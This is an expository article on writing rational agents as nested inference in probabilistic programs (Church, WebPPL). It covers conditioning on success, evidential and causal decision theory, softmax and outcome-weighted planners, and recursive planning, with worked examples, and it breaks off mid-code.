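# Rational agents written as nested inference in probabilistic programs

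## Probabilistic programs, conditioning and two theories of choice

A probabilistic program is a computer program that makes random draws as it runs, so it defines a probability distribution over its possible runs and the values they return. Researchers use such programs to model uncertain situations and infer the likely causes of an observed result. They can also write a decision-maker as a program that guesses an action, simulates what would follow and keeps the guesses that turn out well. Such agents raise a long-disputed question in decision theory, the study of rational choice: should an agent treat an action as evidence about the world, or only as a cause of what happens in it?

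The examples below use two languages, Church and WebPPL (pronounced "web people"). WebPPL is newer and probably easier to read, since it is a small subset of JavaScript plus random sampling.

### A machine, a tester and a condition

The online textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* has an example set in a factory. A machine makes widgets of uneven quality, which the program represents as a number from 0.2 to 0.8. A tester lets through only the widgets above some threshold. Slightly rearranged, the WebPPL code runs:

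```
var machine = Categorical({
  vs: [0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8],
  ps: [0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05]
})

var passed = function(threshold) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var widget = sample(machine)
    condition(widget > threshold)
    return widget
  })
}
```

The first statement defines a distribution. `vs` lists the possible values and `ps` their probabilities, so 30% of widgets have the value 0.5. The line with `sample` draws one widget. The line with `condition` discards every run in which the proposition in brackets is false.

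This program is small enough to work out by hand, since it makes one draw with seven possible results and so has seven possible runs. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. The condition discards the runs that drew 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 and leaves those that drew 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which have probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Dividing each probability by their total, 0.35, makes them sum to 1. A widget that got past the tester therefore has quality 0.6 with probability 4/7, 0.7 with probability 2/7 and 0.8 with probability 1/7. Statisticians call the distribution before conditioning the prior and the distribution after it the posterior.

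`Infer` carries out this calculation. WebPPL's *Inference* page defines it as an operator that takes a function with no arguments, which represents a random computation, and returns the distribution of that function's return values. Listing the runs, as above, is one way to compute the answer and is called enumeration. When a program has too many runs to list, or infinitely many, WebPPL uses methods that approximate the distribution from samples. According to WebPPL's *Conditioning* page, statements such as `condition` produce an error when used outside a call to `Infer`.

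One can also understand conditioning as rejection sampling, which runs the program, keeps the result if the condition holds, and otherwise discards the run and starts again. The first edition of the textbook, in its chapter on *Conditioning*, uses this procedure to define what a conditional query means. Over many runs, the share of kept runs that return some value v approaches P(v and the condition) divided by P(the condition), the usual formula for the probability of v given the condition. The two definitions differ only in special cases, for instance with continuous quantities, where rejection sampling may almost never accept a run even though the conditional distribution exists.

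A softer statement, `factor`, keeps a run but changes its weight. It adds a number to the logarithm of the run's probability, which multiplies the run's weight by the exponential of that number. *The Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Languages*, another online book, gives an example that flips three fair coins, a, b and c, and returns the number of heads. The statement `factor((a || b) ? 0 : -2)` leaves a run's weight unchanged if a or b came up heads and otherwise multiplies it by exp(−2), about 0.135. Of the eight equally likely runs, the penalty applies to two: the run with no heads and the run in which only c shows heads. After renormalising, the probability of zero heads falls from 12.5% to 2.2% and that of one head from 37.5% to 34.1%, while two heads rises to 47.8% and three to 15.9%. `condition` is the extreme case, in which the penalty is infinite and the failing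 runs keep no weight. `factor` matters for the theory of choice because a programmer can pass it a utility, so that runs with better outcomes get more weight.

In these languages, each call to a random function is a fresh draw, so two identical calls to a fair coin agree only half the time. To make two parts of a program depend on the same toss, the programmer has to draw once, store the value and use it in both places, which gives a shared draw. Church has an operator for this, `mem`, which makes a random function store its first result for each input and return it on later calls. For example, with `mem`, a function for whether it rained on a given day returns the same result for Tuesday every time the program calls it.

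### An inference inside an inference

`Infer` is an ordinary function, so a programmer may call it wherever any other function could go, including inside a program that another `Infer` is working on. This is nested inference. The factory gives a use for it. Suppose nobody knows where the tester's threshold lies, and an observer sees three widgets come through, of quality 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. What should the observer conclude about the threshold? The first edition of the textbook, in *Inference about inference*, gives the threshold five possible values with fixed prior probabilities, and with that prior the outer program reads:

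```
Infer(function() {
  var threshold = categorical({
    vs: [0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7],
    ps: [0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1]
  })
  var good = passed(threshold)
  observe(good, 0.6)
  observe(good, 0.7)
  observe(good, 0.8)
  return threshold
})
```

The call `passed(threshold)` runs the inner `Infer` and returns a distribution over widgets, whereas `sample(passed(threshold))` would return a single widget. The `observe` lines use the distribution directly. Each is shorthand for drawing a value from `good` and conditioning on that value being equal to the number seen, which multiplies the weight of the run by the probability that `good` assigns to that number.

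Listing the outer program's runs means going through the five thresholds. For each threshold, the inner inference discards the widgets that fail and divides the probabilities of the rest by the share that passes.

| Threshold | Prior | Share of widgets that pass | Weight after the three observations | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.00016 | 1.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.00073 | 7.1% |
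| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.00933 | 91.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0% |

The weight in the third row is 0.4 × (0.2/0.35) × (0.1/0.35) × (0.05/0.35). Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 have zero weight because a tester with either threshold would have rejected the widget of quality 0.6. Among the remaining thresholds, stricter ones make three good widgets in a row much more likely, because lenient ones also let mediocre widgets through.

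The inner condition affects only the inner distribution. `passed(0.7)` discards 95% of the widgets, but this does not change the probability that the threshold is 0.7, because the inner `Infer` renormalises before it returns its result to the outer program. Without the three `observe` lines, the outer program therefore returns the prior over thresholds. If the programmer removes the inner `Infer` and writes the draw and the condition directly in the outer program, a single `condition(widget > threshold)` discards whole runs, thresholds included, and it discards a larger share of the runs with strict thresholds. With no observations, the probability of the most lenient threshold, 0.3, would then rise from 10% to about 22%, and that of the strictest would fall from 10% to just over 1%.

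The flat and nested programs still give different results after conditioning on the evidence. In the flat program, which takes three draws from the machine and requires each to pass the tester and match the observed quality, the thresholds 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 have posterior probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. These are just the prior probabilities, renormalized after removing the thresholds that the evidence rules out. The threshold 0.5 therefore gets 57%, compared with 91% in the nested program. Neither program contains a mistake, but they describe different factories. In the nested program, the tester keeps drawing until it finds a good widget and the observer sees only the widgets that pass, whereas in the flat program the machine makes exactly three widgets and all of them happen to pass.

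In the textbook's first version of the example, the tester is a function that draws a widget, returns it if it passes and otherwise calls itself again. This is rejection sampling written by hand. Replacing the function with an inner `Infer` gives the same distribution without specifying how the tester finds a passing widget. An observer can then reason about any process that reliably produces a result meeting some condition, such as another agent pursuing a goal.

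### Where the languages came from

*Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2008) introduced a programming language of the same name, built on Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. The language is named after Alonzo Church, who invented the lambda calculus. Modellers had tended to describe each probabilistic model in a mixture of English and mathematics and write its inference by hand. Church gave them one language for describing models and general methods for inference in all of them. Its counterpart to `Infer` is `query`, and because `query` is an ordinary procedure, Goodman and colleagues could define it by rejection sampling in a few lines of Church. Near the end of the paper, they noted that one query inside another could represent an agent reasoning about another agent. They acknowledged that their implementation was not yet efficient enough for typical machine learning work, and that their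 description of a faster sampling algorithm left out some details needed for nested queries.

WebPPL grew out of a class that Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2014) turned into a web book, *The Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Languages*. The book builds the language step by step and applies it to computer graphics, conversation and the meaning of sentences. Goodman and Tenenbaum (2016) moved their textbook, *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, from Church to WebPPL for its second edition. It uses probabilistic programs to model the human mind, including intuitive physics, concept learning, social reasoning and language understanding. A third online book, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, covers planning. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford announced it as a way to build richer models of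 human planning that include biases and limited rationality.

One reason to use programs rather than more specialised notations is the range of distributions they can express. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, state that the mathematical core of Church can represent any probability distribution that a computer could calculate. This result implies nothing about speed. Kjellerstrand, a long-time WebPPL user, reports in *My WebPPL page*, a collection of his models, that the language has not been updated for a while and that he has to run it on an old release of Node.js, the software that executes JavaScript outside a browser. The code in the textbooks is still a compact and exact way to state a model of an agent.

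### Evidential and causal expected utility

A decision theory needs a rule for scoring actions, and the usual one is expected utility. Each possible outcome gets a number for how good it is, and an action's score is the sum of these numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. The hard part is deciding which probabilities to use. The chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She makes a table with columns for "will pass" and "won't pass", sees that in either column she has more fun if she doesn't study, and concludes that she shouldn't study. She wrongly treats passing as fixed, when it depends on what she does. Suppose she thinks her chance of passing is 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. If her utilities are 1 for passing after study, −8 for failing after study, 5 for passing without it and −2 for failing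 without it, then studying scores 0.1 and not studying scores −0.6.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) generalises that repair. It scores an action by the probabilities that the agent would assign to the outcomes on learning that she had taken the action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summing over the outcomes o.

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the same sum with a different probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a set from outside) × U(o).

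Setting a variable from outside means fixing its value and cutting it off from whatever would normally determine it. In a program, the programmer replaces the line that draws the action with the chosen value and leaves everything else unchanged. The causes of the action then keep their earlier probabilities, whereas conditioning on the action would revise them. The two methods give the same expected utility when every connection between action and outcome runs forward from the action. They can differ when the action is also evidence of something it does not cause, such as an earlier forecast of the action or a shared cause of the action and the outcome.

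The chapter states the same contrast using the columns of the student's table. EDT requires columns whose probabilities do not change when the agent learns what she does, and CDT requires columns that her action cannot influence. Each side accuses the other of repeating the student's mistake. One argument for EDT is that probability is a clearer notion than causation, which Bertrand Russell wanted to expel from philosophy altogether. Another comes from utility theory. If the desirability of a proposition is the probability-weighted average desirability of the ways it could be true, then the evidential score of an action is its desirability, and a defender of CDT has to accept that a rational agent sometimes picks the less desirable act. Defenders of CDT reply that EDT recommends whatever would be good news, while the purpose of choosing is to bring good things about.

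EDT and CDT give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. An agent faces a transparent box containing £1,000 and a black box whose contents she cannot see. She may take the black box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice, and put £1,000,000 in the black box if it predicted she would take only that box and nothing if it predicted she would take both. In the chapter's version, she is 95% confident that the million is there if she takes only the black box and 5% confident if she takes both. Her choice cannot change what the black box holds, but it is strong evidence about the contents. EDT favours taking only the black box and CDT favours taking both, and philosophers have argued over the case for more than fifty years.

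In the smoking lesion problem, a gene takes the place of the predictor. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but the gene (a lesion in the version that gave the problem its name) causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Tobacco companies once promoted a similar story to explain why smokers fell ill more often. The agent's utility is 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for both and −10 for cancer without smoking. She assigns an 80% probability to cancer if she smokes and 20% if she does not, and the gene accounts for the whole difference. Smoking makes her better off by one point whether or not she has the gene, so CDT recommends smoking, while EDT, on these numbers, recommends abstaining.

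## Choosing an action by conditioning on success

EDT and CDT both need a score for every action before the agent can choose one. A probabilistic program can reach a choice by another route: the programmer supposes that the agent has already got what she wanted, and uses `Infer` to work out which action she probably took. *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* builds its account of how people understand each other on this idea. Its starting point is a principle of rationality, that an agent tends to choose actions she expects to satisfy her goals. In WebPPL the principle becomes a short function, slightly adapted here:

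```
var chooseAction = function(state, transition, goalSatisfied) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var candidate = sample(actionPrior)
    condition(goalSatisfied(transition(state, candidate)))
    return candidate
  })
}
```

The argument `state` describes the current situation. `transition` takes a state and an action and returns the result, which is random if the world is unpredictable. `goalSatisfied` returns true if that result satisfies the goal and false otherwise. Inside `Infer`, the first line draws a candidate action from the action prior, which gives the probability of each action ignoring the agent's goal. The second line simulates the result of that action and discards the run unless the result satisfies the goal. The third line returns the action. Sampling one action from the resulting distribution simulates the agent.

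The formula for this distribution comes from listing the runs. Each run consists of an action a and a result s, and has probability P(a) × P(s | a). The condition keeps the runs in which s satisfies the goal, G. Adding up the kept runs that began with a gives P(a) × P(G | a), and dividing by the total over all actions gives

P(a | G) = P(a) × P(G | a) / Σ P(a′) × P(G | a′), summing over every action a′.

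Conditioning on success applies Bayes' rule with the action as the hypothesis and the goal as the evidence, except that the agent supposes the goal is achieved instead of observing it.

### Sally and the vending machine

The textbook's example is Sally, who walks up to a vending machine wanting a cookie. The machine has two buttons, and the action prior gives each a probability of one half. If button a always delivers a bagel and button b always delivers a cookie, the condition discards every run with a, and Sally presses b for certain. Now suppose the machine is unreliable, so that a delivers a bagel 90% of the time and a cookie 10% of the time, while b does the reverse. There are four possible runs:

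| Button | Food | Probability of the run | Probability given a cookie |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | bagel | 0.45 | 0 |
| a | cookie | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| b | bagel | 0.05 | 0 |
| b | cookie | 0.45 | 0.9 |

Sally presses the better button, b, only 90% of the time, so she gets a cookie 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If she always pressed b, she would get one 90% of the time. She sometimes presses the wrong button because conditioning on success keeps every run that ends in a cookie, including those in which she chose badly and the machine gave her a cookie anyway.

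The formula also implies that, with equal priors, Sally's choice depends only on the ratio of the success chances. If the buttons gave a cookie 9% and 1% of the time, she would press the better one 90% of the time. If the chances were 90% and 80%, she would press it only 53% of the time.

A programmer can make Sally more decisive by repeating the `condition` line. Each call to `transition` is a fresh draw, so with two conditions the program keeps a run only if two independent presses of the same button both deliver a cookie. The chance of that is 0.81 for b and 0.01 for a, so Sally presses b with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 98.8%. With three conditions the probability is about 99.9%. If the programmer instead calls `transition` once and tests the stored result twice, the second test discards nothing and Sally still presses b with probability 90%.

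### Why the textbook calls this soft-max optimal

The textbook calls this method of choosing soft-max optimal rather than optimal. A softmax planner chooses action a with probability proportional to the action's prior probability times exp(α × U(a)), where U(a) is the action's expected utility and α, the rationality parameter, controls how strongly utility affects the choice. At α = 0, the planner follows its action prior. When α is large, it almost always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

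`chooseAction` fits this pattern if the utility of an action is the logarithm of its chance of success, U(a) = log P(G | a). Then exp(U(a)) equals P(G | a), and the softmax rule with α = 1 is the formula derived above. Conditioning on n independent successes multiplies each action's prior probability by P(G | a) to the power n, which equals exp(n × U(a)), so it gives the softmax rule with α = n.

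A utility equal to the logarithm of an action's chance of success ranks actions in the same order as the chance itself, but spaces them differently. Raising the chance of a cookie from 1% to 2% adds as much utility as raising it from 50% to 100%, and an action that cannot succeed has a utility of minus infinity.

Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, argue that conditioning on success does not model a rational agent. In their example, Alice wants to meet Bob, who goes to the first of two bars 55% of the time, and her own prior probability of going there is also 55%. Conditioning on a meeting raises her probability of going there to 0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²), or about 60%. But if she knows that Bob prefers the first bar, she should go there every time. Tolpin and Dobkin think the mistake is to condition on a future event as if it were a present observation, as though Alice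 knew on each occasion where Bob was heading.

This criticism seems right if `chooseAction` is taken as a standard of rational choice, and Sally's lost cookies are an example of the problem. It has less force against the textbook, where the goal is to model how people behave and how others interpret them, because people do not always pick the better option. Tolpin and Dobkin themselves doubt that random choice is always an error. A man who eats scrambled eggs on 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest may like both, and they would write that preference into the model as a probability. Someone who wants the best action from `chooseAction` can take the most probable action instead of sampling, though with an unequal action prior that action may not be the best one.

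### The action prior as a habit or a cost

Suppose Sally usually wants a bagel and is used to pressing a, so her action prior is 80% for a and 20% for b. Today she wants a cookie from the unreliable machine. The weight of a is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and that of b is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so she presses b 69% of the time, compared with 90% under a uniform prior. Conditioning on two cookies raises this to 95%, because the success probabilities are squared while the prior is still counted once. An action with a prior of zero is never chosen, however many successes are conditioned on.

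The prior can also represent effort. In another of the textbook's examples, the machine has a single button, which Sally may press any number of times, and the prior makes longer sequences less likely. The Church program defines this prior recursively. It adds one press, then stops with probability 0.7 and otherwise repeats, so one press has probability 0.7, two presses 0.21, three presses 0.063, and so on without limit.

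Each extra press therefore multiplies the prior by 0.3. After conditioning on success once, pressing twice is more probable than pressing once only if it is more than 3.3 times as likely to produce a cookie. If one press works more than 30% of the time, pressing twice is always less probable, even if it never fails. On a log scale, where the utility of a sequence is the log of its chance of success, each extra press subtracts about 1.2 from the log prior. Conditioning on success twice represents an agent that cares more about succeeding, and pressing twice then needs to be only about 1.8 times as likely to work. The textbook calls this preference for shorter sequences the principle of efficiency, and it allows an observer who sees Sally press twice to conclude that one press probably doesn't work.

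An equal prior is not quite neutral either, because it depends on how the programmer divides up the options. If the machine had two buttons that both behaved like a, and the prior gave each of the three buttons a probability of one third, Sally's probability of pressing b would fall from 90% to 82%.

### Utility as a chance of success

Most decisions do not have a goal that an outcome either meets or fails to meet. The student of the previous section had four outcomes with utilities of 1, −8, 5 and −2. To use `chooseAction` on her problem, the programmer has to turn utilities into a success event, which takes two steps. The first is to rescale the utilities so that the worst possible outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1:

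u(o) = (U(o) − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The second is to toss a coin that comes up heads with probability u(o) and call heads a success. In WebPPL, `flip(p)` is such a coin:

```
Infer(function() {
  var action = sample(actionPrior)
  var outcome = transition(state, action)
  condition(flip((utility(outcome) - lowest) / (highest - lowest)))
  return action
})
```

The student's utilities run from −8 to 5, a range of 13. After rescaling, passing without studying is worth 1, passing after studying 9/13, failing without studying 6/13 and failing after studying 0. Her chance of success is 0.9 × 9/13, about 0.62, if she studies and 0.2 + 0.8 × 6/13, about 0.57, if she doesn't. Multiplying each chance by 13 and subtracting 8 gives back the expected utilities, 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying.

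This works for any bounded utility, and the proof takes a few lines. Success depends on the action only through the outcome, so

P(success | a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o) = (EU(a) − lowest) / (highest − lowest), summing over the outcomes o,

where EU(a) is the expected utility of the action, computed with the probabilities of the outcomes given that action. By Bayes' rule, P(a | success) = P(a) × P(success | a) / P(success). If there are N actions with equal priors, P(a) is 1/N for all of them, and P(success) is the same number whichever action one considers. P(a | success) is then a positive constant times P(success | a), which rises in a straight line with EU(a). The most probable action given success is the action with the highest expected utility. Whether these are the probabilities that EDT or CDT would use depends on how the programmer writes `transition`.

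In standard utility theory, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, an agent is indifferent between an outcome with a rescaled utility of 0.46 and a lottery ticket with a 46% chance of the best outcome and a 54% chance of the worst. The program replaces each outcome with its ticket, treats a winning ticket as success, and finds the action that most often goes with success. The agent is therefore not assuming that everything will turn out for the best, though conditioning on success can look that way.

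The theorem concerns only the most probable action. An agent who samples from the distribution studies only 52% of the time, and this figure depends on the limits the programmer picked, although the ranking of the actions does not. For example, if the programmer allows for an outcome of −100 that never occurs, both success chances rise to about 0.95 and the student is 50.2% likely to study.

### From influence diagrams to planning as inference

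The rescaling trick is two decades older than Church. It comes from work on belief networks, which are graphs of the probabilistic dependencies among variables, and on influence diagrams, which add decisions and a value to such a graph. Researchers in the 1980s had algorithms for both, and Cooper (1988), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, showed that belief-network algorithms could also solve influence diagrams. He turned each decision into a chance variable and the value into a true-or-false variable whose probability of being true is the rescaled value.

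His worked example has a hidden condition with a prior probability of 40% and a finding that the agent observes before she acts. Action 1 is worth 4 if the condition is present and −1 if it is absent, and action 2 is worth −3 and 7. Rescaled to probabilities of success, these values become 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 1. A positive finding raises the probability of the condition to 62%. Action 1 then succeeds with probability 0.51, which corresponds to an expected value of 2.1 on the original scale, and action 2 succeeds with probability 0.38. Without the finding, action 2 is better, with a success probability of 0.6 compared with 0.4 for action 1. The calculation treats the observation and the assumed success in the same way, as values fixed in the network.

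Cooper fixes each action in turn, computes the probability of success and picks the action that makes it highest, so the prior on actions is irrelevant. Shachter and Peot (1992), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, instead infer the action from success, as `chooseAction` does. They give the decision a uniform prior, condition on success, and prove that the most probable action then maximises expected utility.

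Both papers were motivated by computation. Cooper wanted to be able to use any belief-network algorithm, exact or approximate, to make decisions. His example was a doctor choosing a treatment when the network linking disease to finding is too complex for exact methods. Shachter and Peot pointed out that decision trees and influence diagrams became unworkable for problems of moderate size, while inference algorithms had improved quickly. They called it "most unfortunate" that most inference systems did not include decision making.

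When a problem has several decisions, conditioning on success can favour the wrong first action, because an equal prior on a later decision assumes that the agent will make it at random. Suppose that going left leads to a room with two doors, one that always succeeds and one that never does, while going right succeeds 60% of the time. With equal priors on every decision, conditioning on success gives going right a probability of 55%, even though going left and taking the good door always succeeds. Shachter and Peot avoid this by working backwards. They solve the last decision, replace its equal prior with the solution, and move on to the decision before it. Cooper's method uses a recursion that maximises at each later decision.

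Planning researchers took up the idea in the 2000s. In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) treated a sequence of actions as hidden variables with their own priors and conditioned on reaching a goal state within a given number of steps. This let planners use what he called the "toolbox of inference techniques". In robotics, Verma and Rao (2006), in *Planning and Acting in Uncertain Environments using Probabilistic Inference*, inferred actions from the robot's present state and its goal. They did this partly because the efficient methods for learning a policy (a rule that gives an action for each situation) work when the robot can see its full state but do not extend easily to cases where it cannot.

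Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that both methods fix the length of the plan arbitrarily and produce plans that do not maximise expected reward. A fixed sequence of actions might fall short because it cannot respond if chance moves the agent off course. Toussaint and Storkey made the length random instead. Rewards come at every step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards more. Their model draws a final time T with probability (1 − γ) × γ^T and tests for success only at that time. The chance of success is then (1 − γ) times the expected discounted reward, so a policy that maximises one maximises the other.

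In their model, as in `chooseAction`, the probability of an action given success is proportional to its current probability times its expected future reward. One of their two update rules makes this distribution the new policy, and the planner then repeats the calculation. For Sally, the first update raises the probability of b from 50% to 90% and the second raises it to 98.8%, the same figures as for one and two conditions. In the door example, the first update settles the choice of door, and the second makes left the more probable first move, at 58%.

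The other rule chooses the best action immediately, and with exact inference it amounts to policy iteration, a standard planning method. Toussaint and Storkey tested it on a maze of 100 × 100 squares in which a fifth of moves went astray. It found the same policies as the standard methods wherever the agent was at all likely to go, and it needed less computation. But they cautioned that the saving came largely from knowing the starting square and that other planners could probably match it. They were more interested in using approximate inference on problems with continuous states, where their method differs from policy iteration. Toussaint (2009), in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, added that inference methods cope well with uncertainty and with states made up of many variables. Robots already use them to infer a probable state of the world from observations, and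 planning would use the same methods to infer a probable action.

Psychologists used the idea differently, to model how the brain chooses actions. Solway and Botvinick (2012), in *Goal-directed decision making as probabilistic inference*, start from the view that two systems control reward-based choice: a habit system that stores responses shaped by past rewards, and a goal-directed system that selects actions by their expected outcomes. They model the goal-directed system as having a model of how actions lead to rewards and running it backwards, from reward to action. Botvinick and Toussaint (2012), in *Planning as inference*, describe the strategy as assuming that reward will come and finding the actions that make this assumption most plausible. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial for machine learning researchers, returns to the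 argument from 1988 as the main one, that a decision problem written as inference can be solved with existing approximate inference methods. Levine adds that such models are easy to extend.

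## Weighting actions by expected utility

When conditioning on success, the student's probability of studying depended partly on the limits that the programmer picked for the utility scale. A programmer can avoid the rescaling by computing each action's expected utility inside the program and passing it to `factor`. In *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, Evans and colleagues write the softmax planner in this way. With small changes, their code is:

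```
var softmaxAgent = function(state) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var action = sample(actionPrior)
    var eu = expectation(Infer(function() {
      return utility(transition(state, action))
    }))
    factor(alpha * eu)
    return action
  })
}
```

For a given action a, the inner `Infer` simulates what follows and returns a distribution over utilities, and `expectation` computes its mean, EU(a). The outer `Infer` draws the action, and `factor` multiplies the run's weight by exp(α × EU(a)).

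The runs of the outer program differ only in the action. The draws inside `transition` belong to the inner program, which has already averaged over them. A run that draws action a therefore has weight P(a) × exp(α × EU(a)), and dividing by the total gives the softmax rule:

C(a) = P(a) × exp(α × EU(a)) / Σ P(a′) × exp(α × EU(a′)), summing over every action a′.

In the book's example, Tom is choosing between two restaurants. A bad meal has utility −10, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the French one with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The expected utilities are 3.2 and 5.3, so with equal priors Tom goes to the French restaurant 89% of the time when α = 1 and 99.8% of the time when α = 3. Only differences in utility matter, so adding 100 to the utility of every meal does not change these percentages. Doubling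 every utility has the same effect as doubling α.

### Leaving out the inner call

A shorter program drops the inner `Infer` and applies the factor to the utility of one simulated outcome:

```
var outcomeAgent = function(state) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var action = sample(actionPrior)
    var outcome = transition(state, action)
    factor(alpha * utility(outcome))
    return action
  })
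}
```

This is outcome weighting. A run now consists of an action and an outcome, and its weight is P(a) × P(o | a) × exp(α × U(o)). Adding up the runs that began with a gives

C(a) ∝ P(a) × Σ P(o | a) × exp(α × U(o)), summing over the outcomes o.

The softmax planner averages the utilities and then takes the exponential, while outcome weighting takes the exponential of each utility and then averages. If every action has only one possible outcome, the two programs make the same choices. When chance is involved they can disagree badly. Suppose the agent can have a utility of 5 for certain or take a gamble with a 10% chance of 10 and a 90% chance of 0. With equal priors and α = 1:

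| | Sure 5 | 10% chance of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 5 | 1 |
| Exponential of the expected utility | 148.4 | 2.7 |
| Softmax planner chooses it | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Mean of the exponentiated utility | 148.4 | 2,203.5 |
| Outcome weighting chooses it | 6.3% | 93.7% |

Outcome weighting makes the same choices as a softmax planner that scores each action by

S(a) = (1/α) × log of the mean of exp(α × U) given a,

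instead of by its expected utility. The exponential curve bends upwards, so the mean of the exponentials is at least as large as the exponential of the mean, and larger whenever the outcome is uncertain. S(a) therefore never falls below the expected utility, and the excess grows with the spread of the outcomes. The gamble scores 7.7, well above the sure 5. At α = 1, a run that ends in 10 weighs about 22,000 times as much as a run that ends in 0, so the agent prefers the gamble as long as the chance of winning is more than 1 in 149. An agent that compared expected utilities would want a chance above one half.

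Raising α makes a softmax planner more reliable, but it makes this agent more risk-seeking. Below α = 0.44 the agent chooses the sure thing more often than the gamble, though never more than 62.5% of the time. Above 0.44 it chooses the gamble more often, and as α grows, S(a) approaches the utility of the action's best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is.

Bad outcomes have little effect on choices under outcome weighting. Tom chooses the Italian restaurant 62% of the time because spectacular meals are more common there and bad meals add almost nothing to the mean of the exponentials. If a bad meal had utility −1,000 instead of −10, his choice probabilities would be the same to several decimal places.

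An agent with these preferences is coherent. With equal priors, its most probable action is the one with the highest expected value of exp(α × U), so it maximises expected utility for a different utility function from the one the programmer wrote. Researchers in control theory have studied this objective for decades as a way to represent attitudes to risk, and *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) cites Howard and Matheson's 1972 paper among the classic references. Outcome weighting causes a problem for modellers because a utility scale has no natural unit. Changing the unit can change the agent's most probable action, whereas in a softmax planner it only changes how noisy the choices are.

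The exponential, not the single simulated outcome, causes the risk-seeking. The student's coin-toss program also simulates one outcome per run but ranks actions by their expected utility.

Another fix is to simulate several fresh outcomes of the same action and divide the factor among them. With n outcomes, each weighted by exp(α × U / n), the agent chooses the sure 5 with probability 6% for n = 1, 37% for n = 2, 75% for n = 3 and 97% for n = 10. As n grows, this approaches the softmax planner's 98.2%. The same formula applies when the inner `Infer` estimates expected utility from n samples instead of enumerating the outcomes, so an estimate from few samples makes the agent somewhat risk-seeking again.

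### Several actions in a row

An agent that will act more than once has to predict its own later choices. In the softmax planner, the programmer handles this with two functions that call each other. `agent` returns a distribution over actions in a given state, and `expUtility` returns the expected utility of an action, including what comes after it:

```
var agent = function(state) {
  return Infer(function() {
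    var action = uniformDraw(['left', 'right'])
    factor(alpha * expUtility(state, action))
    return action
  })
}

var expUtility = function(state, action) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var next = transition(state, action)
    if (isFinal(next)) {
      return utility(next)
    } else {
      var nextAction = sample(agent(next))
      return utility(next) + expUtility(next, nextAction)
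    }
  }))
}
```

A path of four squares, numbered 0 to 3, can show the order of the calls. A hiker stands on square 1 and has time for two moves. Square 0 has a hut, which is worth 5 and ends the walk. Square 3 is a summit worth 10, but she must cross ice to reach it from square 2, and she succeeds only 10% of the time. If she fails, she stays on square 2. Ending on square 1 or 2 is worth nothing, and α is 1.

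| Call | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `agent(1)` | needs the value of each move from square 1 | waits for the calls below |
| `expUtility(1, 'left')` | reaches the hut, which is final | 5 |
| `expUtility(1, 'right')` | reaches square 2 and calls `agent(2)` | waits for the calls below |
| `agent(2)` | needs the value of each move from square 2 | waits for the calls below |
| `expUtility(2, 'left')` | ends on square 1 with no time left | 0 |
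| `expUtility(2, 'right')` | 10% chance of the summit | 1 |
| `agent(2)` returns | e / (e + 1) for right | right 73%, left 27% |
| `expUtility(1, 'right')` returns | 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0 | 0.73 |
| `agent(1)` returns | compares 5 with 0.73 | left 98.6%, right 1.4% |

The value of going right is 0.73 rather than 1 because the hiker predicts that she will sometimes turn back on square 2 by mistake. This prediction is accurate only if she still chooses by the same rule when she gets there. Some agents, such as those that discount the future in certain ways, change their rule over time.

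Because `expUtility` calls `agent` for every state that might come next, the recursion produces a policy rather than a fixed list of moves. Evans and colleagues run it on a grid of 25 squares, where Alice can reach a peak worth 10 by walking along the top of a steep hill or by taking a detour that is four steps longer. Each step costs 0.1 and falling down the hill costs 10. Alice sets off along the hill when her steps always go where she intends, but her first move is away from it when each step has a 10% chance of taking her sideways.

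*Sequential Decision Making*, a tutorial for the similar Python library FlipPy, splits the recursion into three functions that compute the policy, the value of an action and the value of a state. It also passes a count of the remaining steps, so the recursion stops even when the task has no natural end.

### Conditioning a whole trajectory

A flat version of the sequential planner is also possible. The program draws all the moves and all the chance events in one run, adds up the utility and applies a single factor:

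```
Infer(function() {
  var path = simulate(start)
  factor(alpha * totalUtility(path))
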